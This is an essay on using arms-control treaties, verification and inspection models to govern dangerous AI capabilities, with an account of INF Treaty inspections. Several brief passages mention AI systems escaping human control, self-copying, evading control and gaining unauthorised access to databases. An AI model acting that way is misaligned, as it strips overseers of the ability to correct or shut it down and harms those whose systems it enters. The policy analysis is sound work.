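# Can international treaties govern dangerous AI capabilities? The record of nuclear arms control and the problem of rivals who cheat

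## What a treaty can limit and what verification means

In arms control, states, usually rivals, agree to limit the weapons they build, test or deploy. The United States and the Soviet Union began negotiating limits on their nuclear forces in the late 1960s, and much larger groups of states have signed treaties against biological weapons, chemical weapons and nuclear tests. Some researchers now propose similar agreements for the most dangerous forms of artificial intelligence (AI). An obvious objection is that a rival would sign and then cheat. Whether that objection is decisive depends on what the treaty limits and whether the other parties would notice a violation in time to respond.

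### The four steps of a treaty

The parties to an arms control treaty first define a limit. They then declare what they own or do that the limit covers, check one another's declarations, and respond if they find a violation.

Verifying a treaty and settling disputes over it both depend on how negotiators word the limit, and they often choose a limit because outsiders can observe it. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty barred the United States and the Soviet Union from building a nationwide defence against missiles. Nobody can photograph a plan for such a defence, so the treaty also required each country to put its large early-warning radars on the edge of its territory, facing outward. Podvig and Woolf explain in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (2019) that radars placed there could detect an incoming attack but could not guide interceptors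 over the country itself. In *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011), the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, uses the term "collateral constraints" for added rules that make the main limit easier to check, such as a duty to keep all limited weapons at named sites. Many early US–Soviet disputes over compliance (whether a party was keeping to the terms) grew out of vague treaty language.

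Treaties can also require states to declare their weapons. Under New START, the 2010 treaty on American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, the two governments exchanged more than 1,700 notifications in the first 11 months. A declaration proves nothing by itself, since a state that means to cheat can lie in it, but it commits the state to specific claims. If inspectors find a missile where the declaration lists none, that is a violation, whatever the missile was for. Declarations can also reveal carelessness. Hafemeister (2005), in *Presidential Report to the Congress*, describes how Soviet crews briefly parked some missiles just outside two sites where they were due to destroy them. The US government listed this as a violation, and the remedy was to redraw the site boundaries.

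States check declarations from outside and from inside. From outside, they use national technical means, which are their own satellites, sensors and signals intelligence. The United States used these in the early 1980s to discover that the Soviet Union was building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, far from the country's borders. The two sides had agreed in the 1970s not to interfere with each other's technical means or hide forbidden activity from them. The Los Angeles Times' *To Catch a Treaty Cheater* credits this rule with much of the confidence in those agreements.

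An on-site inspection is a visit by foreign or international inspectors to a place that the agreement covers. Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished a class of American and Soviet missiles, American inspectors kept a permanent post at the gate of a missile factory in Votkinsk and X-rayed missiles as they left. Most inspections are routine, but some treaties also let a party demand a challenge inspection at short notice when it suspects a violation. The Congressional Research Service points out that states would run their satellites with or without a treaty, whereas inspectors have access only under one. A state that leaves a treaty can therefore shut out the inspectors at once, but other states can still observe it by satellite.

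The last step is responding to a suspected violation. A government can ask for an explanation through diplomats or through a commission set up by the treaty. If the answer is unsatisfactory, it can change its own forces to cancel the violator's gain, or withdraw from the treaty. The US–Soviet treaties created no independent body to settle disputes or punish violations, so each government judged the evidence for itself.

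### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

Monitoring is collecting data, verification is judging from that data whether a party is keeping the agreement, and enforcement is what the other parties do once they have found a violation. In the Krasnoyarsk case, American monitoring established that the Soviet Union was building a radar and which way it faced. Verification required arguing about the treaty's text, because the Soviet government replied that the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed, and offered its own definition of the country's "periphery". Getting the Soviet Union to do something about the radar was a matter of enforcement, which satellites could not help with.

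People who say that verification "doesn't work" may mean that a violator would stay hidden, that the evidence would be too ambiguous to act on, or that everyone would know about the violation and nobody would act. Better sensors help with the first problem, somewhat with the second, and not at all with the third. The Congressional Research Service describes judging the evidence as essentially political, since leaders have to decide whether an ambiguous activity matters and how much risk they will accept.

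Mittelsteadt (2021) warns in *AI Verification* that computer scientists use "verification" differently, to mean analysing whether software behaves as expected. Proving that a program runs correctly does not show that a government is keeping a promise, although a treaty on AI might need both kinds of verification.

### Checks between rivals and checks inside a state

Nuclear history contains two different traditions of verification. In *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026), Ankit Panda and James McKeon, who both come from nuclear weapons policy, complain that AI writers often switch between them without noticing. What they call inter-state verification takes place between the parties to an arms control agreement and concerns the weapons themselves, such as how many missiles a rival has deployed or whether it has tested a bomb. Intra-state verification examines a civilian industry inside a country.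 Its model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that civilian nuclear programmes stay civilian and try to promptly detect any diversion of enough material to matter for weapons.

Writers on AI governance have reason to borrow from the IAEA, because AI is mostly a civilian industry run by private companies. Krawec's *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* goes through the agency's tools one by one for that purpose. But the two settings differ in who is likely to cheat. A national regulator can catch a company that hides its work from the government, though it can't protect a foreign rival if the government is doing the hiding.

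An AI agreement would probably need both supervision of an industry and checks between rivals, which may be why the two are so easy to confuse. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) sketches a US–China agreement under which laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large computing clusters would have to keep tamper-evident records under their own national law. This part resembles industry supervision. A jointly governed secretariat would then compare reports drawn from those records with chip inventories and ask for access if something looked wrong. At that stage the rivals would be checking each other, and each would worry about what else the other might learn from the visit.

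Panda and McKeon add that technology has at times held back nuclear verification, but that domestic and international politics have been the main obstacle. They expect the same for AI.

### How much verification is enough

No system of checks catches everything. The usual American standard for how much is enough is "effective verification", which comes from Paul Nitze, who led the US delegation when the INF negotiations opened in 1981. In a December 1987 speech, reprinted in a file with the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988), Nitze said that the purpose of verification was to be sure that the other side had not exceeded the limits in "any militarily significant way", and to detect it in time to respond if it had. In the Senate hearings on the treaty, he added that the response was meant to "deny the other side the benefit of the violation".

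This standard is more modest than it may sound. Nitze admitted that the Soviet Union could hide a missile somewhere on its territory. Ruling that out would require, at a minimum, a right to inspect any place at any time without refusal, and the United States did not want Soviet inspectors to have that right on American soil. But Nitze argued that a hidden missile would be of little use. The Soviet Union could not test it, train troops to use it or maintain bases for it without being seen, and a force loses its military value if nobody tests it or trains with it. William Colby, a former director of the CIA, made the same case to senators in February 1988. He granted that the Soviets could hide a few weapons but thought it impossible to hide "an effective military force" (Los Angeles Times, 1988).

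The timing part of the standard comes down to simple arithmetic. Breakout time is the time a violator needs to turn a violation into a usable advantage. Verification is timely if

time to detect + time to respond < breakout time.

If a cheating state needs 24 months to turn hidden missiles into a working force and its rival needs 12 months to field a response, the rival's inspectors and satellites have just under 12 months to find the violation. If the cheating state needs only six months, even detection on the first day comes too late. A treaty can therefore fail the test even with good inspections, because what it limits can be developed too quickly.

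"Militarily significant" is harder to define because it depends on what the treaty limits and what the parties already have. Ford (2009), in *FMCT Verification*, considers a treaty to stop the production of nuclear material for weapons. China had perhaps 200 to 300 warheads at the time, so secretly making material for another 30 would not have overturned the military balance. But for a country with no nuclear weapons, material for even one or two would matter a great deal. The lower the permitted level, the smaller the violation that counts, so a total ban needs checks that can detect the smallest violations.

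Small violations can also add up, or show that a party is testing how much it can get away with. So in 1992 Secretary of State James Baker added a second requirement, that the checks should reveal patterns of marginal violations even when they pose no immediate risk. The Foreign Service Journal (2009) advised American officials to say openly when effective verification was out of reach, and noted that the United States could still pursue an agreement if it judged that doing so was in its interest.

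### What an AI treaty would be about

"Dangerous AI capabilities" covers several risks. AI systems might help someone carry out a biological or cyber attack. Armed forces might let software make decisions, above all the decision to use force. And an AI system might escape human control, so that the people responsible could no longer correct it or shut it down. Some of this is no longer theoretical. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) notes that AI models have found and exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases.

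None of these is an object an inspector could count. Most of the abilities are also dual use, meaning they have harmless as well as dangerous applications. A model that finds a flaw in a hospital's software can help the hospital repair it or help a criminal break in. Before anyone can verify a limit on AI, negotiators have to turn the worry into what *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) calls concrete, checkable claims. For example, they could replace the goal "AI must stay under human control" with a claim that somebody could check, such as "No one has run more than this amount of computation on these chips without declaring it."

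An AI model consists largely of numbers, called weights, which determine how it turns an input into an output. The weights are random at first. During a training run, computers show the model enormous amounts of data and repeatedly adjust the weights until it performs well. The largest runs often take months and use thousands of specialised AI chips in data centres. After a run, the weights are stored in a file, which anyone who has it can copy.

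Compute is the amount of computing work that chips do, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each one addition or multiplication. It equals the number of chips, times the operations each chip performs per second, times the number of seconds. For example, 10,000 chips that each sustain 400 trillion operations per second perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. A tenth as many chips would take 1,000 days to reach the same total. A treaty could set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a run must be declared, monitored or forbidden. To calculate a run's compute, inspectors would need to know how many chips there are, how fast they are and how long they have been running.

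Daley's proposed agreement contains a rule of this kind. Each side would have to declare in advance, and allow monitoring of, any training run above a set amount of compute on the chips that the agreement covers. The rule governs development and applies while the work still needs buildings, chips and a great deal of electricity. Daley calls such monitoring "moderately transparent", since data centres and their power supplies are visible and an agreement could compel their operators to hand over logs.

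Rules on use apply to what people do with a finished model, such as a ban on letting software decide to fire a weapon or on using AI to attack another country's power grid. They aim more directly at the harm and leave civilian research alone, but they are harder to check from outside. Mittelsteadt observes that AI software has no visible markers, so an inspector cannot tell by looking at a drone whether a person or a program controls its weapons, and that military secrecy makes a state unlikely to open all of its code. Even if an inspection finds no violation, the next software update can make that finding out of date.

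Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that outsiders can verify and audit constraints on both the development and the deployment of the most advanced AI. They may be right, but development and deployment require different evidence. Outsiders can learn a good deal from chip counts and power bills about whether someone is training a large model, but very little about what an army does with a model it already has.

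By September 2026, concern about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). Nuclear arms control had weakened by then. New START had expired in February, and no treaty replaced it, according to Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania.

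## The argument that a cheating rival makes verification pointless

Nitze's test for verification was whether a government would learn of a violation in time to cancel its benefit. Critics of arms control reply that the test is no help against a bad-faith party, a state that signs an agreement intending to break it in secret if it benefits from doing so. They cite interwar Germany and the Soviet Union, and some now apply the argument to China and AI.

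### The argument and who makes it

Put as strongly as possible, the argument runs as follows.

1. A secret lead in dangerous AI would be worth more to a rival government than anything a treaty could offer it.
2. Such a government will sign if signing slows its competitors, and will then cheat.
3. A democracy that signs will keep its word, because its courts, legislature and press would expose or stop a violation.
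4. Checks will not correct the imbalance, because the democracy will miss the violation, find it too late, or find it and do nothing that hurts.
5. The treaty therefore restrains only the side that keeps it, and that side would be safer without one.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, come close to endorsing every step. Michaela Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded semiconductor companies. They write that China favours AI arms control because "Beijing intends to cheat and use the tools to create differentiated advantage". They argue that Americans would mostly obey the rules, because treaties have legal force in the United States, while the Communist Party would make sure that nobody in China did. They also suggest that China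 would have a reason to want arms control even without cheating, because it is behind in the most capable models and the hardware to run them, so anything that slows everyone else helps it.

Their evidence for Beijing's intentions is its conduct under trade agreements, together with the German and Soviet precedents. That is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't settle what China would do under an agreement with serious checks. The two motives are also in tension. If China gains from a treaty because it slows the United States, getting caught cheating would end that gain, which lasts only as long as the United States complies.

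US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a shorter version of this argument on 8 September 2026: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (quoted by the Center for American Progress, 2026). Strictly, this is an argument against the United States pausing alone. It counts against a treaty only if China would keep going after promising to stop.

Beijing has its own suspicions. That same month Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, called for a slowdown in AI development and continued limits on China's access to advanced chips. The state-run Global Times called the proposal a "Cold War playbook" for AI, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). A social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster had already warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country, Thorbecke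 (2026) reports in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*. By one estimate China has a seventh of America's computing power, and *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026) describes a worry in Beijing that talk of safety is a pretext for preserving that gap.

So Dodge and Hochberg fear a treaty that would let China catch up, while Chinese state media fear one that would keep it behind. Secret cheating poses the same problem for both countries. Wagman (2026) points out in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that Beijing would have every reason to defect if it restrained its developers while believing that American laboratories were secretly advancing. Beijing also doesn't have to accept that American courts and newspapers guarantee American compliance, since a classified programme can escape both.

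### Four claims inside the argument

The fourth step, on why checks fail, contains three separate claims, and a further claim is that the whole enterprise is misconceived. These four claims are worth separating because they require different evidence.

One form of the argument is that nobody will see the cheating. The Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme after signing the treaty that banned such weapons. Iraq hid the extent of its nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War and kept most of its biological programme hidden for years afterwards, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected over a family dispute. Coe and Vaynman (2019) recount the Iraqi case in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. They expect warships to be easier to limit than cyber weapons of similar impact, because a warship is large and doesn't resemble anything civilian. AI is more like a cyber weapon. Dodge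 and Hochberg go further, claiming that "proprietary technological models make effective verification impossible".

**Cheating may be detected too late.** A critic can grant that inspectors are competent but argue that the breakout time is too short. Wagman accepts this danger and proposes acting earlier. Governments would agree in advance on early signs, such as a sharp rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself or an unusual jump in the use of computing power, and would slow or pause specified work when they appeared. Waiting until a model could already copy itself or evade control might leave no time to act.

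**Violations will be detected but will have no consequences.** Fred Iklé made this claim famous while he was an analyst at RAND, an American research organisation. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), he argued that the risk of detection deters a violator only if it fears consequences that outweigh its gains. He turned the point into a question in a 1961 Foreign Affairs article, which Roberts (2001) reconsiders at length in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*. Iklé wrote that a violator will go ahead if it thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

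Iklé considered the possible reactions and found most of them weak. Economic and political sanctions would frighten cautious governments more than adventurous ones, and the injured country might drop them for a more promising policy. People around the world would forget the violation. Military responses could be restorative or punitive. Restorative measures return the balance to what it would have been without the treaty, for instance by building the weapons one had given up. Punitive measures go further and leave the violator worse off than if it had never cheated. Iklé doubted that restorative measures would deter anyone, since the cheat would reason "heads you lose, tails we're even". Punishment might deter, but the injured country would have to be ready for what Iklé called a "double sacrifice", heavier defence spending and the risk of a faster arms race.

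Roberts adds two difficulties that Iklé did not foresee. First, a violation of a treaty with many members may threaten only a few of them. Middle Eastern states took little interest in North Korea's nuclear cheating, and East Asian states took little interest in Iraq's. Second, allies may not believe the accuser, or may find it more convenient to dispute the evidence than to join in sanctions.

*Enduring Arms Control Myths* (Dodge, 2026) offers a political explanation for the inaction. Leaders who have signed a treaty become invested in it, and no government likes telling voters that they have become less safe. Dodge says that Germany violated the Versailles Treaty from the day it was signed in 1919, and that Moscow rarely faced serious consequences for its later violations. Among other remedies, Dodge proposes that Congress, before approving a treaty, demand an analysis of the most likely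 violations and a list of concrete consequences for each. If that would help, governments can correct their failure to respond. Iklé, who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, seems to have thought so too.

**Only states that don't need an arms control treaty will keep one.** The strategist Colin Gray made this the central argument of *House of Cards: Why Arms Control Must Fail* (1992) and called it the arms control paradox. Gray argued that countries arm because they have political quarrels. The worse the quarrel, the more useful a limit on weapons would be and the less either side will want it. When the quarrel fades, both sides disarm anyway and people credit the treaty. As the arms control researcher Sibylle Bauer summarises it, arms control is "impossible when needed and not necessary when possible". Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, applies the idea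 to the present, arguing that meaningful agreement is impossible because the United States wants a stable status quo while China and Russia want to overturn it.

Gray's claim is the most sweeping, because neither better sensors nor firmer enforcement would weaken it. It is also the easiest to check against history. An analysis in War on the Rocks, an online journal of security policy, looked beyond the American–Russian relationship and concluded that states can agree on arms control in tense periods as well as calmer ones. Gray could answer that agreements made in tense times limited nothing important, but his claim would then be about how much treaties limit, and he would need a way to judge which limits are important.

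### An inspection game

A simple model shows what each claim depends on. A government is deciding whether to break a treaty in secret. If it gets away with it, it gains g. If the other side catches it in time, it loses c, compared with having kept the treaty. Let p be the chance that the other side catches it in time. On average, cheating then brings

(1 − p) × g − p × c.

Cheating fails to pay when this comes to zero or less, and rearranging gives

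p ≥ g / (g + c).

The units are arbitrary, because only the ratio of gain to loss matters.

| Gain if unseen (g) | Loss if caught (c) | Detection needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 3% |
| 10 | 30 | 25% |
| 100 | 30 | 77% |
| 100 | 300 | 25% |
| 10 | 0 | no rate is enough |

With a gain of 10 and a loss of 30, inspectors who would miss three violations out of four still deter cheating. Anyone who says that the cheating will go unseen is claiming that p, the chance of detection, is below even one in four. Whether that is true depends on sensors, inspectors and spies, and the answer may differ between kinds of weapon.

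When the gain rises to 100 and the loss stays at 30, the detection rate needed to deter cheating rises to 77%. This is the hostile half of Gray's paradox. Rivals intent on getting ahead see a large gain in cheating, and few inspection systems could reliably catch three violators in four. The friendly half is the top row, or a case with an even smaller gain, where a state has so little reason to cheat that it needs hardly any monitoring. Verification can be useful between these extremes, a possibility that Gray's paradox in effect rules out. In the second row, for example, the temptation to cheat is real, but inspectors could plausibly achieve the detection rate needed to deter it.

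If China were to pull away in AI, "nothing else would matter", Bessent has said, according to *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026). Taken literally, that makes g enormous and pushes the bar towards 100%. But some of the dangers would fall on the cheat as well. Suppose that a secret project worth 100 carries a one-in-ten chance that its builders lose control of the system and cause an accident, with a loss of 500. The expected gain drops to 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40, and the bar falls from 77% to 57%. A government will make that deduction only if it believes in the risk, and there are some signs that Beijing might. Xue Lan, who heads the state's expert committee on AI, has said that models should not be allowed to improve themselves continuously without human involvement, and a Chinese internet regulator warned in September 2026 of "extreme loss of control".

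If c is zero, cheating brings an expected gain of (1 − p) × g, which is positive unless detection is certain, and even then the cheat breaks even. This is Iklé's "heads you lose, tails we're even", and spending more on satellites would not change it. The only remedy is to raise c. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) proposes that the United States threaten to throttle trade to bring China into a mutual agreement. The same threat could later serve as the penalty for breaking that agreement. As the fourth row shows, a tenfold increase in the penalty brings the required detection rate back to 25% even when the prize is 100.

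Late detection lowers p, because p is the probability that the other side finds a violation in time. Suppose that each month of cheating carries a 5% chance of discovery. The chance of discovery over 12 months is then 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%, and over 24 months it is about 71%. With the same inspectors, a violator that needs only three months to reach the point where others can no longer stop it faces a risk of 14%, which is too low to deter even the modest temptation in the second row. If the other side needs longer to respond than the violator needs to finish, p is effectively zero.

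The model holds p fixed, but somebody has to keep paying for the inspections. In a fuller version, the inspecting side also chooses each period whether to inspect. If an inspection costs it 1 unit and always finds any cheating, and a missed violation does it 50 units of harm, it will inspect only when it thinks the chance of cheating is above 1 in 50. If nobody ever cheated, it would stop inspecting, and the other side would then gain by cheating. The two sides settle into a pattern where cheating occurs about 2% of the time. A treaty that fixes the number of inspections in advance removes this problem, because the violator can no longer count on inspections stopping.

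Deterrence depends on the violator's own estimates of p, g and c. It can fail even when the true values should deter cheating, because a government that overrates its ability to hide violations will cheat anyway.

### Warning the side that keeps the treaty

Verification has a second use, and it works even on a rival that nothing deters. It tells the honest side when to stop complying.

In the free-bet case, a restorative response gives the violator no reason to hold back. But "tails we're even" is a tolerable result for the injured party. If it discovers the cheating in time and rebuilds, it is roughly where it would have been with no treaty. The fifth step of the argument, that the honest side would be safer without a treaty, therefore requires a rival who not only intends to cheat but does so, unseen or unanswered, for long enough to get ahead.

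Suppose that the honest side gains b if both keep the treaty and suffers damage d if it learns of cheating too late, and that timely discovery leaves it no worse off than having no treaty. If q is the chance that the rival cheats, signing is worthwhile when

(1 − q) × b ≥ q × (1 − p) × d.

If b is 20, d is 100, and the rival is as likely to cheat as not, signing without any checks is not worthwhile, because the expected gain is 10 and the expected loss is 50. The gain and loss are equal when p reaches 80%, and at 90% the treaty is worth having even though the rival cheats half the time. If the chance of cheating rises to 80%, the required p rises to 95%. If the rival is certain to cheat, the expected gain is zero, and no amount of checking makes the treaty worth signing unless having to hide slows the cheating down. Hiding often does slow it, as Nitze argued about missiles that the Soviet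 Union could neither test nor train troops to use.

Coe and Vaynman reach a similar result in a formal model. They imagine that one state can arm very quickly, the other can respond only slowly, and monitoring is perfect. If the first state cheats, the second sees it at once and responds as fast as it would have without a treaty, so it has lost nothing militarily by signing. While the deal holds, both sides save the cost of an arms race. They conclude that with good enough monitoring, it doesn't matter whether either side is trustworthy or wants to overturn the existing order. This comes close to directly contradicting Gray.

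The weak point is the phrase "exactly as slowly". A country that keeps a treaty for decades may lose the ability to do what it promised not to do. Dodge argues that this happened to the United States, which lost much of its skill in developing and producing warheads after it stopped testing nuclear weapons in the 1990s. If Dodge is right, the treaty itself lengthened the American response time, and detection that would once have come early enough now comes too late. The honest side therefore needs to keep its factories and people ready, which uses up some of the money the treaty saves. Dodge recommends, among other things, being able to carry out a fully instrumented nuclear test within two years.

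Warning can also be the whole purpose of an agreement. Daley suggests that Washington and Beijing might accept reciprocal warning while they continue to compete. Each side would let the other see enough to avoid being surprised, without accepting a cap on what it builds. Daley thinks this is plausible only if neither side expects a temporary lead to last, because a state that expected a short lead to become a permanent monopoly would not want to reveal it. By November 2026 Bessent, too, was describing arrangements that require very little trust. The two governments had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such a channel is no substitute for checks, since it only passes on what a government chooses to report.

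### Whether states mostly keep their promises

All this assumes that a government decides whether to cheat by weighing the likely gains against the likely losses. In the 1990s, legal scholars and political scientists argued over whether governments behave that way.

Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that states keep most of their treaties most of the time and rarely cheat deliberately. In their account, treaties are voluntary, so governments negotiate terms they can accept. Once a treaty is in force, bureaucracies follow it by default because constantly reconsidering it would take too much time and effort. Governments also accept a general norm that agreements should be kept. When they do fall short, it is usually because the wording is ambiguous, they lack money or administrative capacity, or social changes take time. Chayes and Chayes therefore put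 little faith in sanctions, which are costly and seldom used, and recommended reporting, consultation, technical help and patient settlement of disputes.

In their reply, *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom agreed that compliance was high but disputed what it proved. If states mostly sign treaties that require what they would have done anyway, they will comply without enforcement, and their record will not show how they would behave under more demanding treaties. They measured an agreement's depth by how far it moves states from what they would have done without it. Deeper agreements bring larger gains but also make cheating more tempting, so they need stronger punishment to hold.

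The treaties that reassured Chayes and Chayes belong in the top row of the inspection game table, where a 3% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. A treaty that stopped a government from building the most powerful AI it could would be a deep one and belong further down, so the good general record of compliance is weak evidence that it would hold. But Downs and colleagues said only that deep agreements need enforcement, not that they must fail, so their view is much less pessimistic than Gray's.

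Roberts's review of arms control since 1961 contains evidence for both sides. The United States had joined more than 30 arms control measures in 40 years, and many states had kept a good deal of what they promised, but some had signed intending to cheat. Roberts distinguishes states that are willing to comply from those that are not. A willing state may need only clearer definitions and help with paperwork, which would be wasted on a state acting in bad faith. Foreign governments cannot easily tell which kind of state they are dealing with, and one purpose of inspections is to find out.

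### When inspectors see too much

States rarely sign arms control treaties, which is puzzling if monitoring can remove the need for trust. Coe and Vaynman argue that fear of cheating cannot fully explain this, because a state can always prove its compliance by allowing inspections. Their explanation is that inspections reveal more than compliance, since an inspector who confirms that a base holds no forbidden missiles also learns how to attack it.

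In their model one state could arm and the other watches. With the discounting of future payoffs left out, the state that could arm will keep a deal if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k.

The right side is the temptation to cheat. A period of secret arming costs k and succeeds with probability λ, and success is worth G more than what the state would get if the deal collapsed. The left side is the deterrent. S is the value the deal creates by sparing both sides an arms race or a war, and the watching state can use it to reward compliance. The violator forfeits that reward if its arming succeeds, because everyone then knows, or if the other side detects an unfinished attempt, which happens with probability τ. Better monitoring raises τ and makes the deal easier to keep, while a larger prize or a quicker route to it makes the deal harder to keep.

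The penalty for cheating here is the loss of the deal, and it requires no court or sanctions. This bears on Iklé's worry that a violator risks nothing, since that is true only if the treaty was worth nothing to the violator.

The temptation to cheat thus sets a minimum level of monitoring, and the danger of exposure sets a maximum. Above the maximum, the watching state would know so much that it would rather attack, or build up its own forces, than keep the bargain. A deal is possible only if the minimum lies below the maximum. If a host would accept inspections that catch up to 60% of violations, a deal is possible when the minimum is 25% but not when it is 77%.

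Coe and Vaynman test the idea on three periods of rivalry that together account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries. In the 1990s Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections even though it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. It believed, with some reason, that the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured Washington, which contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it needed to be sure of Germany. The great powers did manage to limit large warships, which spies could count without anyone's permission.

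The Iraqi case weakens the bad-faith argument because it shows that shutting out inspectors, though it makes a government look like a cheat, is poor proof of a violation. Iraq was planning to resume its programmes once sanctions ended, but at the time it was hiding its vulnerability. The Americans took the lack of evidence as a sign of skilful concealment.

The severity of the trade-off depends on what the treaty limits and what else is at the site. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing nuclear material with a ban on turning it into bombs. Production takes a long time and requires a few large plants. Making bombs from the material is quick and small-scale and could happen at many military bases, so checking the second ban would mean opening all of them to inspectors. Access is also less risky where civilian firms own the sites and a free press has already published much of what an inspector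 might learn, and riskier in a closed state whose army runs the sites.

Large AI data centres are few and often privately owned, which makes verification easier. But the same chips may serve hospitals, banks and armies, and a company's most valuable secrets are in the machines an inspector would want to examine. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes how states would like to curb a costly military competition in such technology without limiting its valuable civilian uses. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) replies to sceptics who think only futuristic technology could make a deal with China cheat-proof. It proposes giving auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies. That could answer the complaint that nobody would see the cheating, but it is also the kind of access governments fear most. Daley expects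 AI to make this trade-off harder, because better tools for analysing inspection data would catch more violations and also extract more secrets from the same visit.

### What the treaty record can settle

Case histories can show whether anyone found the cheating, how long that took, and what the other parties then did, but not what a government intends. If violations stayed hidden for decades under serious inspection, the critics are right about detection. If other states found the violations only after the violator had a usable weapon, better inspectors would not have been enough. If other states found the violations early and the violator still kept its gains, Iklé's pessimism was justified.

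The record makes verification look better than it was, because it omits violations that nobody found. It also omits treaties that governments never signed because neither side would open its bases. As Downs and colleagues argue, a clean record means little unless the treaty took away something its members wanted. The INF Treaty did, because it made both superpowers destroy missiles they had only recently deployed, under the most intrusive inspections they had yet accepted, and Russia later broke it.

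## The INF Treaty: intrusive inspection and a later violation

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union was deploying a new missile, the SS-20, which carried three nuclear warheads and could reach all of Western Europe. It travelled by road, so crews could hide it and move it quickly. In 1979 NATO, the American-led military alliance, offered to negotiate and planned to put 572 American missiles in Western Europe from the end of 1983. Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks in November 1983 and came back in 1985. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty on 8 December 1987.

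The *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, published in full by the U.S. State Department, required the United States and the Soviet Union to give up every ground-launched missile with a range of 500 to 5,500 km, along with its launchers, and never to make or flight-test more. The ban covered ballistic missiles, which a rocket launches high into the air before they fall towards the target, and cruise missiles, which fly on wings like small unmanned aircraft. It applied to both nuclear and conventional warheads. Missiles fired from ships, submarines and aircraft remained legal, and Russia later took advantage of that exception.

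### Zero instead of a ceiling

For most of the talks, the two governments negotiated over ceilings. The Soviet side first proposed 300 missiles and aircraft each, the American side later proposed 140 launchers each in Europe, and at Reykjavik in October 1986 the two leaders agreed on 100 warheads each, none of them in Europe. The Reykjavik formula would have let the Soviet Union keep 33 SS-20s in Asia, along with the bases, crews and factories to support them. An American analyst who saw one there in a satellite photograph could not have judged compliance without knowing how many others there were. In July 1987 Gorbachev agreed to eliminate the missiles entirely, which meant that a single confirmed sighting after the deadline for destroying them would prove a violation.

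Banning the missiles entirely made evidence of cheating easier to interpret. It also ended the legal training, repair and production that could have concealed illegal activity, although a missile hidden in a barn remained just as hard to find. The treaty's counting rules also put the burden of proof on the owner. The longest stage of a banned ballistic missile counted as a whole missile. So did a closed canister of the type used to launch one, unless the owner could show that it held something else. If a launcher had ever fired a banned missile, every launcher of that type counted as a launcher for that missile.

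By May 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American. Most of the 1,000-missile difference came from missiles with ranges of 500 to 1,000 km. The Soviet Union had declared 926 of these, while the United States had declared 170 and deployed none of them.

### How the inspections worked

When they signed the treaty, the two sides exchanged lists of every base and support site, with coordinates, site diagrams and the number of missiles and launchers at each. The entry for Postavy, in what is now Belarus, shows nine SS-20s and nine launchers. The parties updated the lists every six months. Until it was destroyed, each missile had to be at a listed site or in transit between two of them, and no journey could last more than 25 days.

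The treaty took effect on 1 June 1988. In baseline inspections that July and August, inspectors visited the declared sites and checked their counts against the lists. They then watched the missiles being destroyed. Each side gave at least 30 days' notice and brought its deployed missiles to the elimination sites in complete military units, so that no regiment could keep a few back. During the first six months, each side could also destroy up to 100 of its longer-range missiles by launching them. When a base closed, the other side had 60 days to confirm, in a close-out inspection, that nothing remained.

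Short-notice inspections guarded against the return of missiles. Each side could carry out 20 inspections a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, for a total of 185. The host had nine hours to get a team of up to ten inspectors to the site, and they could stay for 24 hours. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, a chapter of the official history of the inspections, records that each country used all 60 of its inspections in the first three years. The inspectors wrote their report on the spot, and the American and Soviet team chiefs signed it.

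Inspectors could go only to sites that were, or had been, on the lists, because the United States did not want Soviet inspectors roaming its territory. Each side relied on its satellites to monitor undeclared places, and both promised not to hide banned missiles from them. For up to three years, either side could also require the other to open the shelter roofs at a base for permitted long-range mobile missiles and move the missiles outdoors within six hours so that satellites could photograph them. Each side could make this demand six times a year.

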